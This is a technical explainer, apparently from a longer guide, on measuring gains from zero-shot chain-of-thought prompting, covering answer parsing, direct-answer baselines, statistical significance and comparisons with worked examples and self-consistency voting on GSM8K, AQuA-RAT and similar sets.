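|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 96.5% | 86.9% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 14.7% | 82.4% | 85.8% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 52.8% | 39.9% | 87.6% | 0.1% |
| 8 | 72.9% | 16.1% | 86.4% | 0.1% |
| 16 | 81.1% | 4.6% | 84.5% | 0.1% |

With one example, the fixed pattern could read only 3.5% of the answers, and 3.0% were correct. That makes about 86% of the readable answers correct, almost the same as the score from the second prompt. The model was solving the problems all along and not writing the hash marks. (For scale, the trigger sentence itself added between 2 and 14 points on the three models in the study.)

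The fixed pattern also produces a misleading trend. As the number of examples grows, accuracy scored with the pattern rises from 3.0% to 81.1%, while accuracy scored with the second prompt falls slightly. The extra examples taught the model how to end a solution, but did not make it better at solving the problems.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's results were similar to Qwen's. With one example, 87.3% of its answers were invalid under the fixed pattern, and it scored 10.6%, compared with 78.0% with the second prompt. Mathstral-7B, a model trained for mathematics, copied the ending more reliably. Only 17.3% of its answers were invalid, and it scored 60.8% under the fixed pattern and 72.2% with the second prompt.

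So worked examples remove the need for a second round only if the model copies their ending, and a modern chat model may not copy it from one or two examples. An explicit instruction about the format works with fewer examples. With the instruction and one example, Qwen's invalid rate under the fixed pattern fell from 96.5% to 0.7%. But the instruction may lower scores. When Pushkin and colleagues used the second prompt both with and without the instruction, Qwen scored 2 to 5 points lower with it, at every number of examples. The other two models' scores changed by less than 2 points in either direction.

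In a similar test not designed around worked examples, Verma scored one frozen set of Qwen3-8B's GSM8K outputs with three rules. Taking the last number gave 90.37%. Taking the number after the hash marks gave 87.87%, or 33 fewer correct answers, partly because some responses gave their final value later in the text. A looser rule, which matched phrases such as "answer is" or a closing equals sign, gave 54.59% because it often extracted a number from the middle of the working.

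Taking the last number as the answer can also cause scoring errors. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* that two widely used open-source evaluation programs score GSM8K this way. A model prompted without examples often puts its answer in \boxed{}, so the programs marked correct answers as wrong. Prompts with worked examples beat the zero-shot prompt under this scoring, but the zero-shot prompt beat all of them once the program read the number in the box.

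They also blanked out the worked examples piece by piece under the uncorrected scoring. Examples that kept only the closing phrase "So the answer is" still helped, but fully blanked examples did no better than having no examples. This is strong evidence that the examples helped these recent models by prompting them to state a final answer, as the second round does. For older models such as LLaMA2-7B, though, worked examples raised accuracy even after the correction.

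### The second round with chat models

The 2022 prompt is a single text, and the model continues it from the last word. A chat model instead receives a conversation in which hidden markers separate the user's messages from its own, so the tester can't just add an answer prompt to the end of the model's message and send it back as a question.

The usual substitute is a new user message. The tester sends the original message, the model's reply, and then a request for the final answer as a single number. The request should be a plain instruction, because half a sentence such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is" is an odd message for a user to send. Pushkin and colleagues used an instruction as their second prompt.

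Some software also lets the tester write the start of the model's reply, which is called prefilling. This is closer to the original method because the model continues from words already in its own message. For multiple-choice questions, *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) ends the prefilled text with a parenthesis, so the model should write the option letter next, and the program reads the letter from there. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* used prefilling to get direct answers by opening the answer box and letting the model add at most 16 tokens.

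Reasoning models complicate both methods. A new user message normally starts a new chain of thought, so the model may solve the problem again instead of reporting its first answer. The tester then scores the second attempt. Switching off reasoning for the second call avoids this where the model allows it, and prefilling the reply may also work.

A reasoning model's first reply also has two parts, the thinking and the visible answer, and the parser should read only the visible answer. In a test on GSM8K problems, *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) removed the thinking before looking for an answer. The visible answer can be empty. When Verma ran Qwen3-8B with thinking on and a cap of 256 tokens, the thinking used all of them and the model scored 8.4%.

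### One call or two

Most recent tests get the working and the answer from one reply, and the evidence suggests this is usually good enough. They most often ask for the answer in \boxed{}, which marks it off from the other numbers in the reply. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026), the parser failed to find either a boxed answer or a usable number in only 0.25% of first replies.

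A fallback helps when a reply has no box. *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (2026) describes a sensible rule for GSM8K, which takes the first number in the last box or, if there is no box, the last number in the final 160 characters. The 160-character limit matters when a reply trails off or is cut short, because the last number in the whole text might come from an early step.

A fixed phrase works much like a box, but its reliability depends on how consistently the model uses it. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) found that an existing evaluation program often rejected correct maths answers because of their format, and fixed this by telling the model to write "ANSWER:" before the number. In *ABCD* (2026), a test on multiple-choice questions, the main pattern matched more than 95% of outputs from most models but only about 70% to 80% from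 two DeepSeek models, mainly because of formatting faults such as missing spaces. With that pattern alone, the two models could have lost up to 30% of their correct answers, so *ABCD* added looser patterns to catch the rest.

Taking the last number in the output as the answer doesn't require the model to follow an answer format, so it is useful for old models and for outputs someone else has already collected. But the last number can match the correct answer by coincidence. The chain for Megan's candy that ended with the pieces for Day 2 would score as correct because the day number happens to equal the answer.

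Taking the first number as the answer suits the second round, where the text contains little except the answer. It works poorly on a single reply that includes the whole chain of thought, because the first number there usually comes from the question. In the solution for James's plane, it is 150,000, the price. Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, dropped the second round for all 20 of their models. They describe their rule as taking the earliest token that fits the answer format, though they also mention looking for phrases like "The answer is" and scanning backwards.

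One result looks like a parsing error. Gemma3-12b, a Google model, scored 20.87% on AQuA-RAT with a plain question and 23.23% with "Let's think step by step", which is about what random guessing would give. The same model solved more than 85% of GSM8K under both prompts. When told to act as an expert, it scored 67.32% on AQuA-RAT. The expert prompt probably made the model phrase its answer in a way the parser could read, though it might also have helped a little with the algebra.

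Another language model can read the answer from almost any phrasing, but this takes more computing and adds a new source of error. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, the program took the last bold text or the last number, and then Claude Opus 4.6 checked that this was the intended answer. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) uses a model only when the pattern finds nothing. That model is given the correct answer and checks whether that answer appears near the end of the output.

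Showing the reader the correct answer is risky. The model's solution to the ferris-wheel problem about Adam has the correct 81 in its last calculation but ends with 36. A reader that only looks for 81 near the end could accept this solution. It is safer to have the reader copy out the model's final answer without seeing the correct one, and let a program compare the two.

A second call to the same model is still the best choice when the model ignores format instructions, or when the tester suspects that the instruction lowers accuracy, as it may have done for Qwen. In Pushkin and colleagues' few-shot runs, the second call left at most 0.6% of answers invalid for every model. However, as in Wendy's problem, the model can supply an answer that its working never reached. A tester can limit this by making the second call only for replies that finished without a readable answer, and by rerunning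 unfinished replies with a higher cap.

For a new test on a chat model, a reasonable default is to ask for a boxed answer in a single call, fall back to the last number in the output if there is no box, and count how often the fallback was needed. The direct answers and the chain-of-thought answers need the same parser, and a parser that reads one kind better than the other would distort the measured gain.

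Verma recommends checking the parser against a hand-marked sample that includes outputs with several boxes, units or broken formatting. Fifty outputs from each condition would have exposed Qwen's 96.5% and probably Gemma's near-chance scores. The write-up should give the exact parsing rule, including how it treats commas, units and multiple candidate answers, and whether a missing answer counts as wrong. Some researchers replace a missing answer with a random option, as *ABCD* did. On AQuA-RAT, that would credit about one in five unreadable answers.

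## Choosing the direct answer to compare against

The gain from chain-of-thought prompting is its accuracy minus the accuracy of direct answers. If a tester gets direct answers in a way that raises their accuracy by 10 points, the measured gain falls by 10 points, even though chain-of-thought accuracy stays the same.

The direct-answer score can move much further than that. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested four models on GSM8K and MATH, a set of competition problems, with the models' reasoning modes switched off. The models averaged 83.8% when the prompt asked only for a boxed final answer, 71.6% when it also told them to answer directly without any reasoning, and 32.8% when the researchers wrote the start of each reply themselves ("The answer is", then an open box). If the same models scored 85% with a chain of thought, the gain would be about 1, 13 or 52 points,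 depending on which of these scores was the baseline.

### Asking the bare question, requesting an answer, forcing one

The simplest baseline is the question alone, with no instruction about showing work. A modern chat model usually writes out a solution anyway. Lei and colleagues collected replies this way on GSM8K and MATH, and a language model classified 99.7% of them as containing an explicit reasoning step. The gain over this baseline is what the trigger sentence adds to the model's default behavior.

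The requested baseline asks for the answer alone but doesn't prevent the model from writing more, and many models do. When told to answer without any reasoning, models still included a reasoning step in 62% of replies to the same problems, but in only 5% of replies to multiple-choice questions. A requested baseline may therefore be cleaner on AQuA-RAT, where the model picks an option, than on GSM8K.

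In the forced baseline, the evaluator writes the start of the model's answer and stops the model after a few tokens, because some models would otherwise go on to write out their working. When Lei and colleagues let the replies run on, some models gave an answer, explained it and then gave a different one. Others did their working inside the box. The researchers scored the first boxed answer, so later corrections did not count.

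The measured gain from chain-of-thought prompting can depend on how the direct answer is obtained. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* gives a Qwen3 model the problem of finding what number to multiply 10 by in order to divide it by 2/3. The correct answer is 3/2. When told to give only the final answer, without any working, the model still explained in 84 tokens that dividing by a fraction means multiplying by its reciprocal, and it answered 3/2. When the researchers forced an answer by opening the answer box for it, the model wrote "10 × 3/2", which is wrong. With "Let's think step by step", it wrote 218 tokens and answered 3/2. On this problem, chain-of-thought prompting improves on the forced answer but not on the requested one.

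### Where the 2022 baseline fits

Kojima and colleagues began the answer for the model, as a forced baseline does, by putting "The answer (arabic numerals) is" after "A:". But they then let most models write up to 128 tokens, which is enough for a short solution. On the chicken-feed problem, for example, PaLM answered "15 + 25 + 20 = 60".

This working could not help much, because the scoring took the first number as the answer, and the first number in a written sum is usually one of the numbers being added. On the five numeric sets, the 2022 baseline is therefore much closer to a forced baseline than to a requested one, and gains over it are best compared with gains over forced baselines on newer models. AQuA-RAT is less clear, because a model could do some arithmetic before naming an option letter and still get credit.

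In a message to a chat model, the 2022 wording becomes a request, so it doesn't reproduce this baseline.

### How often models write working anyway

The 2026 study of spontaneous reasoning measured how much the choice of baseline matters. Its researchers tested 29 open-weight (downloadable) models with up to 35 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families, with any reasoning mode turned off. Each model answered every question under three conditions, which were a chain of thought, the requested baseline, and the forced baseline, where it could add at most 16 tokens. The questions came from GSM8K, the 398 problems with numeric answers in MATH-500 (a subset of MATH), and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of logic and language tasks. The BIG-Bench Hard results cover only 28 of the models. To keep the results from depending on one prompt, the researchers averaged over 24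 randomly drawn templates that varied in wording and layout.

A requested answer counted as long if it ran past 16 tokens, the forced baseline's limit. The share of a model's requested answers that were long, w, averaged 43% on each of the two maths sets and 32% on BIG-Bench Hard. On GSM8K, w ranged from 0% to 100% across models.

A long answer doesn't always contain reasoning. A language model read a sample of 2,525 requested answers and checked whether each one contained a step that the question did not state. It found such a step in 63% of the long answers on GSM8K and 68% on MATH-500, and in at most 1% of the short ones. Most of the other long answers only added text, such as a restatement of the question. So w is an upper limit on how often a model reasons, and on GSM8K the true share was probably about 27%.

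Long answers were also much more accurate than forced ones. On the MATH-500 problems that models answered at length, 38.0% of requested answers were correct, compared with 17.7% of forced answers and 46.9% of chain-of-thought answers. On the problems they answered briefly, 24.3% of requested answers were correct, close to the 27.9% for forced answers.

Models also wrote long answers more often on harder problems. The requested baseline therefore understates the gain more on the problems where written working can help most.

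### What this means for published gains

The researchers checked 20 published comparisons between prompting or similar techniques and a direct answer, and found that 16 did not prevent the model from writing out its reasoning. They list six of the 16 as asking for the answer alone, six as sending the question or task with no such request, and four as showing examples with answers but no reasoning. They classify the 2022 baseline as an "answer cue", one of the other four, which did constrain the reply.

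The count probably overstates the problem for the four comparisons that used examples. When the researchers put five questions with only boxed answers before each GSM8K problem, average w fell from 43.7% to 4.0%. Examples like these, which Wei and colleagues used for their baseline, seem to stop most models from writing out their working, at least on these problems.

The same result shows that the choice of baseline can reverse a finding. Adding the five examples lowered GSM8K accuracy by 5.7 points on average under the requested baseline, but raised it by 2.9 points under the forced baseline. The examples probably helped a little with the answers, but in the requested baseline they also made the models less likely to work the problem out.

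### Rewording the request

The requested baseline also depends on how the request is worded. The researchers tried six requests on GSM8K. With no instruction about working, every answer was long, so w was 100%. With the instruction "Give only the final answer. Do not show any working under any circumstances", w was still 33%. Forced accuracy stayed between 22.8% and 25.1% across all six requests.

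Four of the six wordings were ordinary ways to ask for a final answer. Requested accuracy was between 6.8 and 17.8 points higher than forced accuracy, depending on which one the researchers used. Changing one sentence in the baseline prompt could therefore change the average gain by about 11 points, even if the chain-of-thought prompt stayed the same. Accuracy rose with w in all 13 models whose w on GSM8K changed by at least 20 percentage points between wordings.

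### Which of two models gains more

The amount of working in the requested answers, w, varies so much between models that the choice of baseline affects which models appear to benefit most, as well as how large the gains are. The researchers ran six larger models through the same tests, and the results for two of them show how this happens on GSM8K.

| | Llama-3.1-70B | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|
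| Long requested answers (w) | 41% | 0.3% |
| Accuracy with a chain of thought | 95.1% | 96.8% |
| Accuracy, requested baseline | 56.4% | 56.5% |
| Accuracy, forced baseline | 34.5% | 56.2% |
| Gain over the requested baseline | 38.8 points | 40.4 points |
| Gain over the forced baseline | 60.6 points | 40.6 points |

(Rounding accounts for differences of 0.1 between the gains and the accuracies.)

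On the requested baseline, Llama reached 56.4% by writing long answers to two in five problems, while Mistral reached 56.5% by answering nearly every problem immediately. Mistral gains slightly more over this baseline, but Llama gains 20 points more over the forced baseline.

Among the 29 smaller models, switching the baseline changed which model in a pair gained more for 83 of 406 pairs on GSM8K and 84 of 406 on MATH-500, or about one pair in five. On BIG-Bench Hard, it did so for 68 of 378 pairs. Using a different template with the same baseline reversed only 4% to 8% of pairs. Many of the reversals involve models with similar gains, but on MATH-500, 50 of the 314 pairs whose gains were more than 5 points apart under both baselines also changed order.

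The choice of baseline can also affect the common claim that chain of thought helps larger models more. The researchers tested this claim on eight series of models, each released by one developer in several sizes. On MATH-500, the gain from chain of thought rose with size in seven series under the requested baseline but only four under the forced baseline. On GSM8K, it rose in four series under the requested baseline and three under the forced one. Eight series is a small sample, but given the difference on MATH-500, reports of this claim should state the baseline.

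### Correcting a gain for long answers

A simple formula connects the two gains. Let C be accuracy with a chain of thought and F be accuracy in the forced baseline. Suppose that long requested answers are as accurate as chain-of-thought answers, and short ones as accurate as forced answers. Requested accuracy is then wC + (1 − w)F. Subtracting this from C gives the gain over the requested baseline:

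C − wC − (1 − w)F = (1 − w)(C − F)

So multiplying the gain over the forced baseline by 1 − w gives an estimate of the gain over the requested baseline. The researchers call this the corrected gain.

The correction was also tested on Qwen4-Max, a commercial model from Alibaba, with its reasoning mode off. On MATH-500, the model gave long answers to 79% of requests for a direct answer, and it gained 16.0 points over the forced baseline. Multiplying that gain by the remaining 21% of requests gives a corrected gain of about 3.4 points. The measured gain over the requested baseline was 2.7 points, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 3.9, which includes the corrected estimate. Reporting only the 2.7-point gain would make written working look nearly useless to this model, when the model was already using it in most of its "direct" answers.

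The gap was smaller on GSM8K, where the researchers ran the model on 100 questions. The model gained 1.4 points over the requested baseline and 6.1 over the forced one. With w at 76%, the corrected gain is 1.5 points. The model's forced answers were already correct 90.2% of the time, so it could gain at most 9.8 points over that baseline.

The formula also works on Llama-3.1-70B, though less precisely. It gives 0.59 × 60.6, or about 36 points, against a measured 38.8.

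A reader who has only a published requested-baseline gain and w can reverse the formula by dividing the gain by 1 − w. For Qwen4-Max on MATH-500, 2.7 / 0.21 gives about 13 points, compared with the measured 16.0. The estimate is unreliable when w is high. At 79%, a 1-point error in the published gain becomes an error of nearly 5 points in the estimate, and at 100% the calculation is impossible.

On MATH-500, the forced-baseline gain ordered 84 pairs of the 29 models differently from the requested-baseline gain, while the corrected gain ordered only 24 differently. On GSM8K, the correction reduced the number from 83 to 48. Raising the cutoff for a long answer from 16 to 32 tokens reduced it further, to 21, and lowered average w from 43% to 30%. A value of w therefore means little without its cutoff.

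### Where the correction and the forced baseline fail

The correction depends on length being a sign of reasoning, which isn't always the case. HotpotQA, a fourth set held back to test the findings, contains questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia passages, and the answers are often long names. There, 37% of requested answers ran past 16 tokens, but only about 20% of those contained any reasoning. Switching the baseline reversed 84 pairs, and the corrected gain still misordered 88. The correction is safer for arithmetic word problems because their answers are short numbers, but a model that often restates the question will still have a high w without much reasoning.

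Starting a model's reply for it can also change its accuracy for reasons other than leaving it no room to work. When asked for the answer, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B replied at length on only 4% of MATH-500 problems, so the two baselines should have given it similar scores. It scored 36.2% when asked for the answer and 50.7% when the researchers began its reply. Correcting for w can't fix this, because w is close to zero. The study doesn't establish why the opening helped, but the result means a forced baseline measures the effect of the opening as well as the effect of having no room to work.

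A tester can check for this by comparing forced answers with short requested answers to the same problems. If the two sets of answers differ a lot, the opening is probably affecting the model.

Scoring can cause a similar gap. The researchers scored most results in two ways. Strict scoring accepts a correct answer only if it is in the required format, here a box. Content scoring also accepts a correct answer in the wrong format. To check content scoring, three of the researchers read a sample of outputs without seeing how either method had scored them. They agreed with content scoring on 98.1% of the 215 GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard answers that only it had accepted.

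The difference was very large for Qwen3.5-122B. When asked for a direct answer on GSM8K, it wrote the number without a box in 31,129 of 38,251 replies. It scored 11.4% in the requested baseline under strict scoring and 40.2% under content scoring, so its gain over that baseline fell from 85.4 points to 56.8. Its forced score was 51.2% under both, because the researchers had already opened the box.

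For the 29 smaller models, the error on GSM8K was in the opposite direction. Content scoring raised chain-of-thought accuracy by 4.1 points on average and requested accuracy by 1.8, so strict scoring slightly understated the gain.

### Which baseline to use

The right baseline depends on what the tester wants to know.

| Question | Baseline |
|---|---|
| Does adding the trigger sentence help people who use this model now? | The bare question, worded as they would ask it |
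| How much accuracy does a product lose by asking for short answers? | Requested, with the product's exact wording |
| How much does written working add to what the model can do without it? | Forced |

The bare question is also the most relevant baseline for judging whether the prompt reveals a latent ability. If a model writes out its working whenever it is asked a plain question, the ability was never hidden, even if the prompt raises accuracy by 60 points over a baseline that forces a direct answer.

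Choosing the wrong baseline can lead a team to use chain-of-thought prompting on the wrong models. The researchers imagined a team that can use it for only a third of its models and wants to pick those that gain most. If the team will ask its other models for short answers but picks by gains over the forced baseline, it loses an extra 8.8 points of accuracy per chosen model on GSM8K and 13.1 on MATH-500. The opposite mistake loses 2 to 3 points. A team that doesn't know how it will ask for direct answers can run half of its trial questions under each baseline without extra calls.

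Some baselines aren't available for every model. The flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer let users switch reasoning off. The tester can still ask such a model for a short answer, but an answer that follows a hidden chain of thought isn't direct. The tester can write the start of the model's reply only if the interface allows it, as Qwen4-Max's did.

Any report of a gain should state the exact request for the direct answer, any words the tester wrote at the start of the reply, the token cap, and whether a reasoning mode was on. It should give the accuracy under each condition as well as the difference, since a gain of 6 points from 90% and a gain of 6 points from 20% mean different things. It should also give w and its cutoff. Measuring w takes little work because it needs no answer key, and on the two maths sets a count from 50 questions ranked the models almost exactly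 as the full run did (a correlation of 0.99).

On MATH-500, chain-of-thought prompting improved Qwen4-Max's score by 2.7 points over a baseline that requested a direct answer and by 16.0 points over a second baseline that forced one. In the requested baseline, 79% of answers ran past 16 tokens. The forced baseline opened the answer box and allowed 16 more tokens.

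## Accuracy gains on six sets of word problems in 2022

Kojima and colleagues published the best-known gains from zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting, for text-davinci-002. The model tried each problem once per prompt with greedy decoding, and the baseline prompt came close to forcing a direct answer.

| Set | Problems | Direct answer | With a chain of thought | Gain (points) | Extra problems solved |
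|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SingleEq | 508 | 74.6% | 78.0% | 3.4 | 17 |
| AddSub | 395 | 72.2% | 69.6% | −2.6 | −10 |
| MultiArith | 600 | 17.7% | 78.7% | 61.0 | 366 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 10.4% | 40.7% | 30.3 | 400 |
| AQuA-RAT | 254 | 22.4% | 33.5% | 11.1 | 28 |
| SVAMP | 1,000 | 58.8% | 62.1% | 3.3 | 33 |

The AQuA-RAT scores overstate how many problems the model solved, because guessing among the five options gives 20%. The 22.4% score for direct answers was barely better than chance. If the model solved some of the problems and guessed on the rest, it solved about 3% of them with direct answers and about 17% with zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting, which scored 33.5%.

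### Why one-step problems barely moved

SingleEq and AddSub did not gain much, and Kojima and colleagues expected this because the problems do not need several steps. One of their examples shows how a direct answer can fail on a problem that needs two. A juggler has 16 balls, half of them are golf balls, and half of the golf balls are blue. Asked directly how many blue golf balls there are, the model answered 8, which is the number of golf balls. With the trigger sentence, it wrote that there are 8 golf balls and then that 4 of them are blue. The model cannot make this mistake on a one-step problem, because the first result is the answer.

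The scores fit this explanation. The model solved 72.2% of AddSub problems when answering directly. At that rate for each operation, it would solve about 52% of two-step problems, but it solved only 17.7% of those in MultiArith. The comparison is rough because MultiArith also includes multiplication and division, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the model had particular trouble combining two operations in a direct answer.

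About a quarter of the direct answers on the easy sets were wrong, so there was still room to improve. Written working seems to do little to prevent errors that come from misreading the problem. In one SingleEq problem, Victor uses 0.625 of a scoop of brown sugar and 0.25 of white sugar, and the question is how much more brown sugar he used. The model wrote that the two amounts were the same and answered 0.

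Writing more also gives the model more chances to make mistakes. In an AddSub problem, Melanie already owns 4 video games and buys three more for $6.95, $7.90 and $7.73. In its chain of thought, the model reached the correct total of $22.58, but then subtracted the 4 games and answered $18.58.

With worked examples in the prompt, Wei and colleagues also found very small or negative gains on SingleOp, a part of the MAWPS collection in which every problem takes one step.

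SVAMP falls between the easy and hard sets, because about 760 of its 1,000 problems take one step. If all 33 extra correct answers came from the other 240, accuracy on those would have risen by about 14 points. The published scores are not split by number of steps, so this is only a guess.

### How large a gain has to be

Kojima and colleagues gave no error bars, reasoning that greedy decoding involves no randomness. But the choice of test problems adds noise, since a different 1,000 problems would have given a different score.

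Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, illustrates this with two models that answer the same 100 true-or-false questions, one getting 50 right and the other 52. Even if each model always gives the same answer to the same question, this gap isn't reliable evidence that the second is better, because the score of a model that gets half of such questions right typically varies by about 5 from one set of 100 to another.

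The standard error measures this kind of variation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the test problems as a random sample from a much larger pool. If a model gets a proportion p of n problems right, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error of text-davinci-002's score on GSM8K is √(0.407 × 0.593/1,319), or about 1.4 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, from about 38% to 43%.

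A gain is the difference between two scores, so it includes the error in both. If the two runs were independent, the standard error of the gain would be the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. On SVAMP, each score has a standard error of about 1.5 or 1.6 points, which gives 2.2 for the gain. The 3.3-point gain is about 1.5 standard errors, less than the 1.96 that researchers usually require to call a difference statistically significant.

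By the same calculation, the gain is about 27 standard errors on MultiArith, 19 on GSM8K and 2.8 on AQuA-RAT. The gain on SingleEq is 1.3 standard errors and the loss on AddSub is 0.8, so chance could easily explain the results on these two easy sets.

The trigger sentence also raised the accuracy of PaLM 540B, Google's largest PaLM model, from 23.4% to 36.1% on AQuA-RAT, a gain close to that of text-davinci-002. On SVAMP, PaLM 540B scored 63.1% with and without the trigger.

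The wording of the answer prompt also matters at this scale. With the shorter "The answer is", zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting raised text-davinci-002's accuracy on SVAMP from 58.7% to 63.7%, a gain of 5 points or 2.3 standard errors. Someone who reported only that result could call the gain statistically significant, but they would have chosen it from two wordings.

### Counting the problems that changed

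The calculations above treat the two runs as independent, but both runs used the same problems. A hard problem tends to be hard under both prompts, so the two scores usually rise and fall together, which makes the difference between them less noisy than calculated. To account for this, a tester has to record which problems each run got right.

Kojima and colleagues published such a count for PaLM 540B on GSM8K. The table gives the share of the 1,319 problems in each group.

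| | Correct with the trigger | Wrong with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer correct | 7.7% | 4.8% |
| Direct answer wrong | 35.3% | 52.1% |

With the trigger, the model's accuracy rose 30.5 points, from 12.5% to 43.0%. It correctly answered 35.3% of the problems that it had missed without the trigger, measured as a share of the full set. It also missed 4.8% of the set, about 63 problems, that it had answered correctly before, which is more than a third of its earlier correct answers.

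In one of the lost problems, Marissa is hiking a 12-mile trail. She walks 4 miles in the first hour and 2 in the second, and wants to average 4 miles per hour over the whole trail. She has one hour left to walk 6 miles, so she must walk at 6 miles per hour. PaLM's direct answer was 6, which may have been lucky, since 6 is also the number of miles left. In the chain of thought, it divided the remaining 6 miles by 4 miles per hour, got 1.5 hours, and concluded that she needed to walk at 4 miles per hour. Other problems were lost because PaLM sometimes produced endless line breaks after the trigger.

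A simple test uses only the problems that one run solved and the other did not. If the trigger made no difference, each run would be equally likely to have solved any one of these. With D such problems, the two runs' counts would typically differ by about √D. PaLM had about 529 such problems, so chance would typically produce a difference of about 23. The actual difference was about 403.

The trigger gave text-davinci-002 a net gain of 33 problems on SVAMP. Whether that gain is statistically significant depends on D, the number of problems that only one of the two runs got right. If the runs were independent, D would be about 480 and the gain would be 1.5 times √D, below the 1.96 threshold. The gain would pass the threshold if D were less than about 280. Kojima and colleagues did not publish D for SVAMP, so the published figures are not enough to determine significance.

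Cheng and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B to compare a zero-shot prompt with a prompt containing eight worked examples on GSM8K. Both prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning. The model got 91 problems wrong under both prompts, 92 wrong only under the zero-shot prompt, and 91 wrong only with the examples. The error totals differed by one, but the model answered 183 problems correctly under only one of the two prompts. If errors under the two prompts had been independent, that number would have been about 315.

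Wang's rule of thumb, drawn from more than a hundred thousand pairs of models, is that the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of one model's score. For SVAMP that is about 1.5 points, so the 3.3-point gain is just over 2 standard errors. The rule may slightly understate the standard error here, since for PaLM on GSM8K the paired standard error is 1.5 points, against 1.4 for the score with the trigger. Chance might produce a gain about as large as the one on SVAMP, and the lack of any gain on PaLM is another reason to doubt it.

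Pairing needs only a file with one line per problem and a right-or-wrong mark for each prompt. A tester can also run each prompt several times with some randomness and average the results for each problem. Wang estimates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models must differ by 11 points to pass the usual threshold without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with both pairing and averaging. AQuA-RAT isn't much larger, so a tester who cares about small gains there should probably do both.

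Greedy decoding gives the same output on every run, so averaging over runs is not possible. A model with a 60% chance of solving a problem when it samples its answers may solve it every time under greedy decoding, and one with a 40% chance may never solve it. Miller advises against lowering the randomness just to make the scores look more stable.

### Compared with worked examples

The trigger sentence led to lower accuracy than the best few-shot prompts of the time. The next table gives results for text-davinci-002 with the eight examples that Wei and colleagues wrote.

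| Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no examples | 17.7% | 10.4% |
| 2 examples with answers only | 33.7% | 15.6% |
| 8 examples with answers only | 33.8% | 15.6% |
| Trigger sentence, no examples | 78.7% | 40.7% |
| 2 examples with steps | 84.8% | 41.3% |
| 8 examples with steps | 93.0% | 48.7% |
| 8 examples with steps, plus the trigger | 92.8% | 51.5% |

Examples that gave answers without reasoning helped a little, and eight were no better than two. They probably showed the model what an answer should look like, which takes only a couple of examples. Accuracy on MultiArith was 45 points higher with the trigger sentence than with these examples.

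Eight worked examples beat the trigger by 14 points on MultiArith and 8 on GSM8K, differences too large to attribute to chance. Some of the gap may come from the parser, which used a different rule for the few-shot runs. With two examples, the lead on GSM8K was only 0.6 points, or 8 problems. Adding the trigger to the eight examples raised accuracy by 2.8 points on GSM8K and lowered it by 0.2 on MultiArith, so combining them had no clear benefit.

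The two methods also led to different mistakes. Kojima and colleagues classified the errors in 50 wrong MultiArith answers from the trigger and all 42 from the eight worked examples. Arithmetic slips caused 11 of the 42 errors with the examples but only 4 of the 50 with the trigger. The examples seem to have taught the model to pack several operations into one line. In one problem, Katie buys 5 roses and 5 daisies at 6 dollars each. With the examples, the model wrote "5 * 6 + 5 * 6 = 60 + 30 = 90". With the trigger, it calculated 30 dollars for the roses and 30 for the daisies, then added them to get the correct answer, 60.

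Worked examples also have to suit the task. When Kojima and colleagues used examples from a set of common-sense questions, accuracy on MultiArith was 27.0%, compared with 78.7% with the trigger. In one problem, Paige recycles 14 pounds of paper and her friends recycle 2, and they earn a point for every 4 pounds. The correct answer is 4 points, but the model answered 3 without writing out any arithmetic. The same mismatch did much less harm on AQuA-RAT, which is multiple choice like the common-sense questions. Accuracy there was 31.9%, compared with 33.5% with the trigger and 39.0% with matched examples.

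A fixed sentence that gets most of the benefit is a reasonable choice for someone with a new task and no examples. On GSM8K, this prompt even beat a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on thousands of worked solutions, which scored 33%. The fine-tuned model reached 55% when a second model, trained to check solutions, picked the best of many attempts.

After correcting the scoring, Cheng and colleagues found that the advantage worked examples had in 2022 has disappeared for stronger models. Even some small models don't benefit from examples, which helped the 1-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 3.2 but not the 3-billion-parameter version.

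### Voting over 40 attempts

Self-consistency, a majority vote over the answers from several chains of thought, raised PaLM 540B's accuracy with the trigger sentence by 10 to 27 points on four of the sets. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had the model write 40 chains for each problem. They drew each of PaLM 540B's tokens at random from the 40 most likely, with a setting that favours the likelier ones.

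A problem about a bike trip shows why sampling several chains and taking a vote helps. Henry stops 20 miles into a 60-mile trip and again 15 miles before the end, and the problem asks how far he rode between the stops. Under greedy decoding, PaLM subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40 miles. Two randomly sampled chains got the correct answer, 25. One subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60, and the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20. Incorrect chains tend to go wrong in different ways, so the correct answer can win the vote even when the single most likely chain is wrong.

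The next table shows PaLM 540B's accuracy with and without voting. The few-shot prompts had eight worked examples, except on AQuA-RAT, where they had four.

| Set | Direct answer | Trigger | Trigger, 40 votes | Few-shot steps | Few-shot steps, 40 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 25.5% | 66.1% | 89.0% | 94.7% | 99.3% |
| GSM8K | 12.5% | 43.0% | 70.1% | 56.9% | 74.4% |
| AQuA-RAT | 23.4% | 36.1% | 46.5% | 35.8% | 48.3% |
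| SVAMP | 63.1% | 63.1% | 80.5% | 79.0% | 86.6% |

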